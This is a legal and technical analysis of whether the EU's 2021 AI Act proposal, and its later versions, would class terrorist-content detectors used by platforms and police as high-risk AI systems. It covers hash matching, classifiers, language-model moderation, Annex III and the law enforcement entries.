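# Whether AI systems that detect terrorist content should count as high-risk under the EU's 2021 AI Act proposal

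## Terrorist content, the tools that find it, and the law proposed in 2021

Social networks, video sites and other hosting services, which store and publish what their users upload, rely on software to find terrorist propaganda. The question of whether that software should count as "high-risk" under European Union law on artificial intelligence dates from April 2021, when two legal texts appeared. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), published on 21 April, sorted AI systems by risk and put heavy duties on a "high-risk" class, which it defined mainly by a closed list of uses. On 29 April, the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, adopted the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784 on addressing the dissemination of terrorist content online* (2021), or the Terrorist Content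 Regulation. It has applied since 7 June 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Terrorist content online*.

The Terrorist Content Regulation presses platforms to act against terrorist content, and large platforms have too much content to do this without automation. According to company figures cited by Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells in *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Identify Terrorist Content Online*, Facebook removed more than 56 million items of terrorist propaganda in 2022, and its own tools found roughly 98% of such material before any user reported it. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) later interviewed 62 officials, company employees and outside experts about the regulation. Its report, *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), describes the same pattern across large social media platforms, where government requests account for only a small part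 of removals. The Commission's list of high-risk uses included programs that rank job applicants but not terrorist content detection, which can determine whether posts about a war stay online.

### What counts as terrorist content

The Terrorist Content Regulation takes its list of terrorist offences from an EU criminal law, Directive (EU) 2017/541. The acts range from killing and hostage-taking to wrecking infrastructure and interfering with computer systems. They are terrorist offences when the perpetrator aims seriously to intimidate a population, to coerce a government or an international organisation, or to destabilise a country's basic structures. Article 2(7) of the regulation then counts five types of material as terrorist content:

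- material that incites people to commit such an offence, by advocating it directly or indirectly (glorifying terrorist acts is the example in the text), and so causes a danger that someone may commit one;
- material that solicits a person or group to commit an offence or contribute to one;
- material that solicits people to take part in the activities of a terrorist group;
- instructions for making or using weapons, explosives or dangerous substances, or for other specific methods, where the purpose is to commit a terrorist offence or help with one;
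- threats to commit one.

The regulation can cover text, images, sound, video and live streams if they are open to the public. It does not cover private messages or groups in which a person decides whom to admit.

Article 1(3) exempts material published for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to prevent or counter terrorism. It also exempts polemic or controversial views expressed in public debate. Whoever applies the definition has to assess the "true purpose" of the publication.

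Suppose an attacker films himself and two people upload the same clip. One is a supporter, who adds a caption praising the killer and urging others to follow him. That is incitement through glorification, and recital 11 of the regulation mentions footage of attacks as one form that glorification can take. The other works for a news outlet and runs the clip in a report on the attack. This use is journalistic, so the clip is not terrorist content, although the two files may be identical. The classification depends on the caption, the uploader and the likely effect on the audience, none of which is in the video. An official told FRA about a similar real case, in which a video would clearly have been terrorist content if a university had not shared it for teaching.

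Material labelled as journalism or academic work may still be terrorist content. Other interviewees told FRA that some propagandists present their material as journalism or education, and that some outlets belong to terrorist organisations. Recital 11 therefore lists a statement's wording, its context and its potential to endanger people as factors to consider. A link to a person or group on the EU's terrorism sanctions list is an "important factor", but not a decisive one.

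Most of the experts FRA interviewed, including a majority of the officials, wanted a clearer definition. They had the most trouble with glorification, because it depends on the author's intent. Some of the academics and civil-society experts would narrow the definition to material that should be removed regardless of context, and one suggestion was footage of beheadings. Software could apply such a rule much more easily than the present one. But the rule would cover news outlets that show the footage as well as supporters who share it, and it would miss much incitement, which need not be graphic.

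### The one-hour removal order

Each member state designates authorities that can order a hosting service to take down terrorist content. Depending on the country, these are police forces, intelligence services, prosecutors, media regulators or, in a few cases, courts. Under Article 3 of the Terrorist Content Regulation, the authority sends the service the exact web address of the item and a statement of why it is terrorist content. The service must then remove the item, or block it throughout the EU, within one hour of receiving the order. If the authority has never sent that service an order before, it must explain the procedure at least 12 hours before sending the first one, except in an emergency. A service that systematically or persistently fails to comply can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

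A service that disagrees that a video is terrorist content must still remove it within the hour and object afterwards. It can delay removal if the order contains manifest errors or too little information, or if compliance is impossible for reasons beyond its control. Staff at some large companies told FRA that they try to assess the item within the hour, but mostly have to remove it before the authority has answered their questions. Officials reported that nearly 90% of orders end in removal. Some officials, however, regard a delay of up to 24 hours as acceptable.

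Authorities also use a gentler tool, the referral. The police or Europol, the EU's police agency, point out an item to a service, which decides under its own terms and conditions whether to remove it. Many authorities prefer referrals because the process is less formal.

Neither tool requires the platform to have a detector, since the authority has already found the item. The pressure to automate is indirect. An authority can declare a service "exposed" to terrorist content after two final removal orders within 12 months. The service must then take preventive measures, although the regulation does not require automated tools. Services therefore have good reason to find such material before the authorities do. Several of FRA's interviewees thought that the emphasis on speed, and the damage to a company's reputation from being known as a host of terrorist content, push services further towards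 automation.

### How detectors work

A detector is any automated tool that flags possible terrorist content. It either recognises copies of files that someone has already judged or estimates whether a new item belongs to a forbidden category.

Software recognises copies by comparing hashes, which are short strings of data that an algorithm computes from files to identify them. When a moderator decides that a video is terrorist content, the software stores the video's hash in a database. It then hashes every new upload and checks for a match. Companies can pool their hashes without sharing users' personal data, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, maintains a shared database of them.

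Changing anything in a file, even the colour of a single pixel, produces a completely different cryptographic hash. The hash reveals nothing about the picture, and two different files almost never share one, but it can find only exact copies. This limitation mattered after the attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. The gunman streamed the killings live on Facebook to fewer than 200 viewers. A user first reported the video 12 minutes after the stream had ended, and by then someone had already posted a link to a copy elsewhere. In the next 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed another 300,000 that had got through, about one in five of the total, according to company figures cited by Macdonald and colleagues. More than 800 visually distinct versions were in circulation.

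Platforms therefore mostly use perceptual hashes, which are computed from the visible patterns in an image, so that similar-looking pictures have similar hashes. Facebook's PDQ turns each photograph into a 256-bit hash. The software counts the bits that differ between two hashes and declares a match if the count is below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more edited copies, but also more harmless pictures that resemble them. Perceptual hashes are also less secure. Attackers may be able to reconstruct an image from its hash, or to add an entry to the database that blocks something harmless, such as a company's logo.

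Both kinds of hashing take a file and return either a match or a non-match. FRA reports that after a match, the service usually removes the post or stops it from appearing, without anyone looking at it. A moderator judged the original posting when adding it to the database, but nobody has judged the new one. The supporter's upload and the news outlet's upload give the same match, and the main way to correct the resulting mistakes is an appeal to a human reviewer. The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, quoted by Macdonald and colleagues, calls hashing "hardly AI, except under the broadest possible definition", which matters because the proposed law covers only AI systems.

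Hashing cannot find new material, so platforms use classifiers, which are statistical models that learn a category from examples. Developers collect a large set of posts, and people label each one as terrorist content or not. The developers train the model on part of this set and use the rest to measure how well it sorts posts that were not in its training data. Once in service, the model scores each new text or image by how likely it is to belong to the category. Video usually goes in as sampled frames and a transcript of the speech.

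The platform sets the cut-off points that determine what happens next. Facebook described a classifier of this kind in 2018, for posts that might signal support for the Islamic State or al-Qaeda. It removed posts with very high scores automatically and sent other high-scoring posts to human moderators, starting with the most likely violations. Most classifier hits on large platforms still go to a person, according to FRA's interviewees. However, a tool may remove an item at once if it meets a preset condition, such as containing an image of a headless body. During high-risk events such as large protests, a platform may take down everything its tools flag and review it afterwards, which can take up to 24 hours. Even when a person reviews an item, interviewees said, a frontline moderator has only 10 to 20 seconds to decide, which is enough for simple cases but not for ones that involve a dialect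 or local politics.

A classifier learns whatever patterns separate the labelled examples, including accidental ones. If the examples come from a few months of a conflict, the model may treat the names of certain towns and politicians as signs of extremism. Those names can stop being useful signs as events change, or even come to indicate the opposite, for instance when a group loses a town it used to hold. The way developers gather examples also affects which patterns the classifier learns. Researchers have collected posts by searching for the titles of Islamic State magazines, which misses supporters who avoid such words.

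Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also classify posts. The operator gives the model a post and the platform's written policy, and the model returns a verdict, usually with a short explanation. The operator can change what the tool flags by rewriting the policy, whereas an older classifier would need new labels and new training. The operator can also include the caption, the surrounding conversation and a description of the account, which gives the model at least some of the information needed to distinguish the news outlet from the supporter. The explanation helps a moderator who checks the verdict, although it may not reflect how the model reached it. Here too, the platform decides whether anyone checks. Macdonald and colleagues also mention a more modest use, in which a moderator asks a system questions about a disturbing image and makes a decision without having to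 look at it.

It is uncertain how well such models solve the problem of context. Macdonald and colleagues concluded that people are better suited than algorithms to judging intention, but they were writing mainly about older classifiers, and their remarks on irony and sarcasm probably apply somewhat less today. In *Blurred Boundaries*, a study by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, van Ginkel, Mehra and colleagues (2025) still found that algorithmic tools on their own are poorly suited to extremist content whose meaning is implicit.

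Terrorist content is hard to detect partly because the people who spread it adapt. They alter known files, replace telltale words with coded ones, and hide their message in jokes or in references that only insiders recognise. Van Ginkel and colleagues describe how extremists have moved towards material that stays just within the rules as platforms have become better at removing open propaganda. Generative AI also lets them produce more of it, in several languages at once. Detectors therefore need continual updating, and their accuracy may change considerably within a year of launch.

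More context can help a detector assess posts more accurately, but it can also mean assessing the people who post, which the law treats quite differently. Much of the information that would distinguish a supporter from a journalist is about the person, such as their earlier posts, contacts and group memberships. Software that uses this information to infer what someone believes or is likely to do is profiling them, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects of an individual.

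### Four test cases

Moderators, detectives and intelligence analysts can all use the same software, so a single answer for all terrorist-content detection would be too broad. Most uses fall into four cases.

The *platform filter* is the most common tool. A hosting service scans what its users upload and removes terrorist content, either under its own terms and conditions or because of a legal duty. The result is a decision about a post, but some platforms also block the user's whole account after a terrorism violation. Some results also reach the police. Article 14(5) of the Terrorist Content Regulation requires a service to inform the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life, but does not require it to look for such threats.

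In a *requested search*, the service runs its detector because the police have asked for help with a particular case. After an attack, for example, investigators might ask a video site to find every upload of the attacker's footage. The operator, software and data can all be the same as in the platform filter, and only the reason for the search differs. A removal order already contains the address of the item, so the service does not have to search for it.

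In a *police content search*, the police or Europol, rather than the platform, scan public posts for terrorist content without evaluating the people who wrote them. FRA notes that Europol's EU Internet Referral Unit has detected and investigated malicious online content since 2015 and sends referrals to platforms. It is unclear how much of this work software currently does. One official told FRA, "Keywords help, hashes help, but mainly it is analyst work."

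*Account scoring* uses a person's posts and contacts to estimate how likely they are to be affiliated with an extremist group. Either the police or a platform may run it. Macdonald and colleagues exclude the identification of people who are becoming radicalised from their study, as a different and even harder task than finding terrorist content. They also exclude tools that use behaviour, such as an abnormal volume of posts, to find accounts that share terrorist content. Whether such a tool counts as account scoring depends on whether it looks for a pattern of distribution or tries to infer what the account holder thinks.

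### The 2021 proposal and its later versions

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal had four tiers. It prohibited a few practices, including certain kinds of social scoring by public authorities. High-risk systems could go on the market only if they met requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. Transparency rules applied to systems such as chatbots and deepfake generators, and all other AI was subject only to voluntary codes of conduct. A detector that was not high-risk would ordinarily have been in that last tier, whatever other EU laws applied to it. Parliament and the Council adopted a revised version in 2024 as the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. They amended it in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and the Commission published draft guidelines that year on which systems count as high-risk.

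## What made an AI system high-risk in the 2021 proposal

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), COM(2021) 206, contains no general definition of "high-risk". To qualify, a tool had to meet the definition of an AI system, and its intended purpose had to bring it under one of two routes in Article 6. These routes cover AI in physical products that already need an independent safety check and the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III. The adopted AI Act kept both routes, and the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines follow them, according to *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions.

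### Whether a detector is an AI system

Article 3(1) sets two conditions. The developers must have used at least one technique from a list in Annex I, and the software must be able to pursue objectives set by people by generating outputs such as "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions". Annex I contains three groups of techniques:

- machine learning of any kind, including deep learning;
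- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems and inference engines;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

A trained classifier meets both conditions. Its developers use machine learning, and the score it gives a post is a prediction. If the platform removes everything above a certain score, the output is also a decision. A large language model that applies a written moderation policy also meets both conditions.

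It is less clear whether hash matching counts as an AI system. It meets the output condition, since a match that blocks an upload is a decision about what appears on the site, but its technique may not qualify. A tool that uses cryptographic hashes performs a fixed calculation and looks up the result in a table. Annex I mentions "knowledge bases" and "search", but in AI a knowledge base usually holds facts or rules from which software draws conclusions, and search usually means working through possible solutions to a problem. If a plain lookup were enough, a library catalogue would also be an AI system.

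Perceptual hashing has a better claim to being AI under the proposal's definition, because the software measures similarity and applies a threshold, which is at least somewhat like a statistical approach. If a neural network computes the hashes, the tool clearly uses machine learning. A tool is not excluded simply because it involves no training. Article 10(6) sets data-management rules for high-risk systems without a trained model, so the Commission evidently expected some to exist. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, an early legal analysis, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) thought the definition was so broad that it captured some features of most software.

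The definition therefore probably covered perceptual matching but not exact matching. This distinction matters little for large platforms, because they run hashing alongside classifiers and a system needed only one listed technique to qualify. It would matter to a company that sold a hash matcher on its own. The adopted AI Act dropped the list of techniques and made the ability to infer central to the definition, which further weakens the case for including exact matching.

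### Why the proposal regulated systems and not models

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. A system is the finished tool, which in a detector includes the model, the cut-off scores, the moderation policy and the screen where moderators see the result. The 2021 proposal mentions models only as parts of systems and imposes no duties specific to models. Article 10 governs the data used to train them, and Annex IV requires providers of high-risk systems to document any pre-trained tools taken from others.

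The Commission borrowed the idea of classifying systems by intended purpose from EU product safety law, which checks a product against the use its maker sells it for. The same language model can filter spam, translate menus or rate criminal suspects, so it has no particular intended purpose until someone puts it to one of those uses. The proposal offered no other basis for classifying it.

The distinction also affects who has to comply. Suppose a video site writes its terrorism policy into the instructions of a general-purpose language model and runs the result on every upload. The site has developed a system and put it into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying it for one's own use. The site would be both provider and user of the detector, although another company trained the model.

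Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that the roles of provider and user would stay distinct. They considered GPT-3, a language model OpenAI offered through a programming interface, and asked who would be the provider of a bot that someone built on it. They argued that the Commission had assumed a vendor would assemble a chatbot and resell it, while customers were increasingly able to configure such models themselves. They suggested dropping the distinction. Their example came from the proposal's transparency rules, but the difficulty is at least as great in moderation, where changing a detector may now mean editing a page of text. The adopted AI Act added separate duties for companies that supply general-purpose models, but those duties do not make a detector built on such a model high-risk.

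### Intended purpose

Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider specifies in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The European Commission explained that classification depends on a system's function and on the "specific purpose and modalities" of its use.

Two companies could therefore sell the same extremism classifier and be in different legal positions. If one markets it to video sites for finding terrorist uploads, its risk classification depends on whether Annex III includes that use. If the other markets it to employers for screening job applicants' posts, it is high-risk because Annex III includes tools for filtering job applications.

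This gives the provider some control over whether its system counts as high-risk. Writing about the proposed ban on manipulative systems, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that vendors could avoid it by selling general-purpose tools and leaving customers to configure them for the forbidden use. They compared this to stalking software sold as an app for tracking one's children. A detector vendor could try to avoid Annex III in the same way, but the definition also covers promotional statements. Leaving the police out of the manual would therefore not help a vendor that then pitched the product to them as a way of profiling suspects.

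A vendor who makes no such pitch has a stronger case that its system is not high-risk, even if misuse is easy to predict. Article 9 of the proposal requires providers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but only for systems that are already high-risk. A moderation tool does not become high-risk merely because a police force might use it to investigate a user.

### The product-safety route

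Article 6(1) classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the laws in Annex II, and that law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. The laws concern physical goods such as machinery, toys, lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. Software that steers an industrial robot or helps to diagnose a disease may well qualify.

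A terrorist-content detector does not qualify under Annex II, which contains no law on online services. The detector would have to be a component of an Annex II product, and a social network is not one. This requirement applies even though Article 3(14) defines a safety component partly by whether its failure endangers people, and a detector that misses a bomb-making guide could contribute to deaths. Annex II does cover the phones on which people watch the videos, as radio equipment, but a hosting service's detector has no safety function for the phone. The one Annex II law with an obvious link to terrorism, on civil aviation security, concerns airports and aircraft. Article 2(2) in any case exempts safety components under that law from everything in the proposal except a review clause.

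### The eight areas of Annex III

Article 6(2) makes a system high-risk if Annex III refers to it. The annex lists uses of AI under eight headings, and a system must match one of those uses, not just fall under a heading's general subject.

| Area | Uses listed in the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|
| 1. Biometric identification and categorisation | Identifying people remotely, live or from recordings |
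| 2. Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| 3. Education and vocational training | Deciding admission or placement; assessing students and test-takers |
| 4. Employment | Recruitment; decisions on promotion and dismissal; allocating tasks; monitoring workers |
| 5. Essential services and benefits | Decisions on public benefits; credit scoring; dispatching emergency services |
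| 6. Law enforcement | Seven uses, including profiling |
| 7. Migration, asylum and border control | Lie detection; assessing the risk a traveller poses; checking documents; examining applications |
| 8. Justice and democratic processes | Helping judicial authorities to establish facts and apply the law |

The critical infrastructure entry does not cover systems that detect terrorist content, because it is limited to safety components of roads and utilities. The adopted AI Act added critical digital infrastructure, but a filter that removes propaganda is not a safety component of that either.

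The areas of education, employment and migration do not cover detectors as hosting services use them, but they could cover the same software used by other organisations. A university would be using an extremism classifier for a listed purpose if it ran the classifier over applicants' posts to decide whom to admit. So would a border authority that used it to judge whether a visa applicant posed a security risk. Both uses resemble account scoring more than content filtering.

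Annex III also includes systems for deciding whether to end "work-related contractual relationships", and recital 36 extends that phrase to people who provide services through platforms. The argument that this covers a terrorism filter is weak. The filter's purpose is to assess posts, and it applies to every uploader, paid or unpaid. It may lead a platform to close the account of someone who earns a living from videos under a contract with the platform, but that loss of income is a side effect. It would be much harder to argue that a tool built specifically to decide which paid creators to drop falls outside Annex III.

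Whether the law enforcement category covers a detector depends on who runs it and whether it evaluates people, so that category needs separate analysis. The biometrics, essential services and justice categories each come close to covering a platform's detector.

### Faces, accounts and legal judgements

An ordinary detector looks for things like flags, weapons, slogans and known footage, none of which is biometric. But a platform could also compare every face in its uploaded videos with a database of wanted terrorists. That tool would fit Article 3(36), which defines remote biometric identification as identifying people at a distance by comparing their biometric data with a reference database, without knowing beforehand whether they will be present. The Annex III entry on remote biometric identification is not limited to public authorities. As Pingen (2021) noted in eucrim, a journal of European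 criminal law, the Commission stressed that all remote biometric identification counted as high-risk.

A face-matching tool for video streams would be high-risk even though it would fall outside the proposed ban on live biometric identification by the police. The ban applies only in "publicly accessible spaces", a term that excludes online spaces under Recital 9. The high-risk entry does not use that term. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the exclusion of online spaces because it left the police free to identify people in live video streams.

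Other uses of images of people are not remote biometric identification. A hash matcher that recognises a known photograph of a terrorist leader compares pictures rather than facial features, so it would miss a new photograph of the same man. Software that detects a face in a video without working out whose it is does not identify anyone. A tool that guessed people's ethnic origin or political orientation from their faces would perform "biometric categorisation". The heading of area 1 includes categorisation, but the only use listed under it is identification. Under the 2021 proposal, such a tool would have faced at most a transparency duty, unless its purpose matched an entry elsewhere in Annex III.

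A provider can therefore change a detector's legal class by adding a single feature. Adding a face-matching module to a filter that lacks one brings it under area 1.

The heading of area 5 refers to "essential private services", which recital 37 describes as services that people need to participate fully in society. A major social network could plausibly meet that description, since a user whom it blocks for a terrorism violation may lose contacts, customers and years of stored material. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius made a similar point about the ban on social scoring, which the Commission had limited to public authorities. They wrote that private companies control infrastructure such as telecommunications and transport, and that excluding someone from it can do as much harm as excluding them from a state service.

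But a system is not high-risk under this heading unless it matches one of the uses listed there. The only listed use involving private services is assessing a person's creditworthiness, which the Commission included because credit affects access to housing, electricity and telecommunications. A system that closes social media accounts does not assess creditworthiness, however serious the result of a closure.

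Annex III's entry on emergency services covers systems that dispatch emergency first responders or set priorities among calls. It is relevant to detection because a detector may uncover a threat to life that the hosting service must report to the authorities. A filter that flags a threat for a moderator, who then telephones the police, does not dispatch responders or prioritise calls. But a tool that ranked incoming threats so that the police knew where to send officers first might well be covered.

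A platform that removes posts because they are illegal has to establish the facts, interpret the definition of terrorist content and apply it to a particular post. Area 8, on the administration of justice, describes almost the same activity, but only where the system assists "a judicial authority". A hosting service is a private company, and its decisions are not judgments, even when it applies a legal definition to millions of posts that no court will see. The Commission included judicial tools because of the risks of bias, error and opacity. Moderation shares those risks, but the wording of Area 8 excludes platforms.

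There is a narrow exception where courts issue removal orders. Software that helped a judge decide whether a post met the definition of terrorist content would be high-risk, because it would be assisting a judicial authority. It is less clear whether the same would hold for prosecutors, because the proposal does not define "judicial authority". The platform filter would not be covered in either case.

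The heading of area 8 also mentions "democratic processes", but in 2021 the Commission listed no use under that part of the heading. The adopted AI Act added systems meant to influence elections or voting behaviour. A terrorism filter can affect public debate by removing posts about a war or a protest, but influencing elections or voting is not its purpose.

### Listing uses instead of assessing systems

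Every system intended for a listed use was high-risk, and a provider could not avoid this classification by proving that its own product was safe. An unlisted system was not high-risk, however badly it performed. For example, the list covered a program that marked tests at a vocational college but not a filter that could wrongly delete a million posts. The classification did not depend on how accurate a particular detector was, how many posts it removed or whether a person checked the results. Recital 32 mentions the severity and probability of harm, but as reasons for putting a use on the list. The adopted AI Act introduced an exception for some listed systems that pose no significant risk.

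The main argument for this method is legal certainty. A company can read Annex III before it builds a system and usually tell whether the system would be high-risk. The alternative would be to judge each system's risk individually. Providers doing this themselves would have an obvious interest in finding the risk low, while a public authority would need enough staff to examine a very large number of products. According to the European Commission, the European Council, made up of heads of state or government, had asked for a clear determination of which applications were high-risk. Most respondents to the Commission's public consultation also preferred rules based on risk to rules for all AI.

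A short list also limits the cost. The Commission considered and rejected mandatory requirements for every AI system. It estimated that, for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supply and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, together roughly 5 to 9% of the system's value. Users would spend an estimated €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. These figures help to explain why the Commission wanted to include few systems, but they are a poor guide to the costs for terrorist-content detectors. A large platform's filter is far from average, and the estimated oversight budget would not pay for one full-time moderator in most of the EU.

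The Commission also said that it had limited the list to systems whose risks had "already materialised" or would probably do so soon. It is debatable whether content filters failed that standard in 2021, since platforms had long used them. Pingen's summary gives spam filters as an example of minimal-risk AI, and a terrorism classifier is technically similar, since both sort incoming messages into acceptable and unacceptable. But function alone is a poor guide to risk, because the two systems' errors have different consequences. The recipient of a wrongly flagged email can usually find it in a junk folder, while a wrongly flagged post may disappear from public view and its author may lose their account. Classifying systems by use can account for that difference, but only if the legislator has listed the use.

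Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius accepted that different levels of risk should attract different rules. They mainly objected to the "cliff edge" between systems on the Annex III list, which had to meet detailed requirements, and systems off it, which faced almost none. They considered the dividing line arbitrary because the proposal did little about the risks to fundamental rights from the many systems left off the list. The Commission could add systems later, but only within the eight areas the list already covered.

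They also argued that leaving a system off the high-risk list could prevent national governments from regulating it. The proposal set harmonised rules for AI systems in general, although most of its duties applied only to high-risk ones. On their reading, a member state that wanted to require independent accuracy tests before anyone could sell a terrorism filter would have had to rely on narrow exceptions in the EU treaties, subject to the Commission's approval. They were less certain about national rules on how platforms use such filters, but expected that companies could at least keep challenging those rules in court.

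Being left off the high-risk list probably creates a smaller regulatory gap for terrorist-content detectors than for many other unlisted systems, because the Terrorist Content Regulation and other EU laws already govern some of what platforms do with them. The argument about national law is more troubling because, if it is right, omitting these detectors from Annex III spared their providers the high-risk duties and also made it harder for any member state to impose similar duties of its own.

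## When detection counts as law enforcement

Point 6 of Annex III in the 2021 proposal lists seven high-risk uses of AI in law enforcement. It is the part of the annex closest to what a terrorist-content detector does. Each entry sets one condition on who uses the system and another on what the system does, usually to a person. A detector falls under point 6 only if it meets both conditions of the same entry.

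### The seven uses

| Use in the 2021 proposal | Who uses the system | What the system does | What Parliament and the Council did with the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Individual risk assessment | Law enforcement authorities | Estimates the risk that someone will offend, reoffend or become a victim | Kept it, as separate entries for victims and offenders |
| (b) Lie and emotion detection | Law enforcement authorities | Tests whether someone is lying, or detects their emotional state | Kept lie detectors; moved emotion recognition to the biometrics area |
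| (c) Deepfake detection | Law enforcement authorities | Judges whether material is fabricated | Dropped it |
| (d) Evaluating evidence | Law enforcement authorities | Judges how reliable evidence is during an investigation or prosecution | Kept it |
| (e) Predicting crimes | Law enforcement authorities | Predicts offences by profiling people or assessing their personality or past crimes | Banned part of it; merged the rest into the entry on offenders |
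| (f) Profiling | Law enforcement authorities | Evaluates personal aspects of someone while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime | Kept it, as point 6(e) |
| (g) Crime analytics | Not specified, but the tool must let law enforcement authorities search the data | Searches large data sets about people for unknown patterns or hidden relationships | Dropped it |

Most of these entries concern judgements about people, but deepfake detection and the evaluation of evidence involve assessing material. The Commission evidently accepted that police tools for judging content could be high-risk, but it did not list tools for finding illegal content. The deepfake entry would still have covered a police detector that also labelled propaganda videos as genuine or AI-generated.

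### Who is a law enforcement authority

Article 3(40) of the proposal defines a law enforcement authority as a public authority responsible for preventing, investigating, detecting or prosecuting crimes or for carrying out criminal penalties. The definition also covers any other body that a member state's law has entrusted with "public authority and public powers" for those purposes, which include protecting the public against security threats. The adopted AI Act has the same definition in Article 3(45), and both texts take it from the EU's 2016 directive on data protection in policing.

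Police and prosecutors plainly qualify as law enforcement authorities. Europol's position was less clear in 2021, because it supports national forces and cannot arrest anyone. The proposal applied to EU agencies that provided or used AI, but point 6 did not mention these agencies. The adopted text added EU bodies that support law enforcement authorities, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) name Europol as one of them.

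These guidelines contain the Commission's most detailed account of how point 6 applies to online monitoring, but they are still a draft. The European Commission published them on 19 May 2026, and its online summary, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), gives 23 July as the end of the consultation. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance guide from the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but none appears to have come out by early December. Even a final version would not be binding. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The court has probably not yet had to apply point 6 to a detector, since the rules for Annex III systems take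 effect only on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Intelligence services, which are likely users of account scoring, complicate the definition. The 2021 proposal exempted systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The adopted Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, so it does not cover a scoring tool that only an intelligence service uses, and not for law enforcement. If the provider also intends the tool for the police, the European Commission would treat it as high-risk, although the intelligence service would not have a user's duties.

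### Whether a legal duty turns a platform into a police force

A hosting service is not a public authority. To bring its platform filter under point 6 of the 2021 text, someone would have to argue that the law has given it the role of one. The argument has four premises:

1. Spreading terrorist content is a crime, so software that finds such content detects crime.
2. The Terrorist Content Regulation obliges platforms to find it.
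3. A company that the law obliges to detect crime exercises public powers, and is therefore a law enforcement authority.
4. A filter run by such a company serves one of the purposes listed in point 6.

Finding terrorist content is partly a matter of detecting crime. Directive (EU) 2017/541 makes public incitement to terrorism an offence, and Article 6 of the Terrorist Content Regulation requires services to keep removed material for six months, partly so that the authorities can use it to investigate terrorist offences. But the directive punishes only people who act intentionally, and a filter can remove a file without establishing the uploader's intent or even identity. Platforms also remove much material simply because it breaks their own rules. The EU's choice of legal basis also weighs against treating detection as law enforcement, since it adopted the regulation under its power over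 the internal market rather than its powers over criminal justice.

The claim that platforms are obliged to search for terrorist content is weaker. Removal orders do not require a search, and even an "exposed" service chooses its own preventive measures. Article 5(8) rules out any general duty to monitor uploads or use automated tools, although platforms are under strong pressure to automate. This objection is less convincing for a very large exposed service, which may be unable to comply in practice without a detector.

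The argument depends most on the premise that a duty to fight crime amounts to a public power. Public powers let their holder do things that private parties may not, such as arresting people or searching their homes. A platform that deletes a post acts on its own servers and under a contract with the user. Many private firms have duties that help prevent crime, such as banks, which must report suspicious payments, and shops, which in some countries must refuse to sell knives to children. If such a duty were enough, every bank would be a law enforcement authority. The definition also requires a member state's law to entrust the body with its powers, whereas the duties here come from an EU regulation.

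The definition of a law enforcement authority depends on legal authority, so a platform's influence does not make it one. A critic could argue that deciding what hundreds of millions of people may publish is a greater power than most police forces have, and that may be a good reason to regulate platforms strictly.

The remaining premise fails for an ordinary filter even if the others hold. Sorting posts into acceptable and unacceptable does not estimate anyone's risk of offending or test evidence for a prosecution. Profiling and crime analytics come closer, but both require more than classifying a post. A platform filter therefore falls outside point 6 of the proposal for two independent reasons.

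### "Or on their behalf"

The 2021 wording did not make clear whether private contractors were covered. Six of the seven entries in point 6 covered systems intended for use "by law enforcement authorities", without mentioning companies that work for them. The Commission did include systems used on behalf of public authorities elsewhere in the proposal, in the ban on social scoring and the entry on public benefits, so the omission from point 6 counts against reading contractors into the text. However, Article 3(4) defines a user as someone who uses a system "under its authority", and a police force that directs a contractor's every step arguably does that. This argument hardly applies to a platform that runs its own software at the request of the police.

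Parliament and the Council closed most of this gap by adding "or on their behalf" to the entries they kept. The European Commission explains in paragraphs 79 to 81 of its draft guidelines that, without these words, a provider could avoid the high-risk rules by selling only to private firms, although the risk to the people affected would be the same. On the Commission's reading, a private firm acts on behalf of a public authority if the authority has delegated an activity to it or asked for its support "in specific cases". It acts on its own behalf if it does the work "either on a voluntary basis or to comply with a legal obligation".

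The Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering because EU law requires it to. The firm acts for itself, so its system is not high-risk under point 6. A platform filter closely resembles this system, since both companies search material that their customers supply and may have to tell the authorities what they find. If anything, the platform has a better claim to be acting for itself, because EU law does not require it to use a detector. A platform filter does restrict what people can publish, while the accounting firm's system only produces an alert. This difference affects how much harm the systems do, but not whom the companies act for.

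Under this rule, a government that hires a platform to screen uploads for terrorist propaganda has delegated police work, and the platform acts on the government's behalf. If the same government instead passes a law requiring the platform to do the same screening, the platform acts for itself. This is odd, because users would notice no difference and the law is more coercive than the contract. The Commission's position is still defensible, because the alternative would treat nearly every corporate compliance department in Europe as acting for the police. But it lets governments obtain large amounts of screening without triggering point 6, as long as they require it by law.

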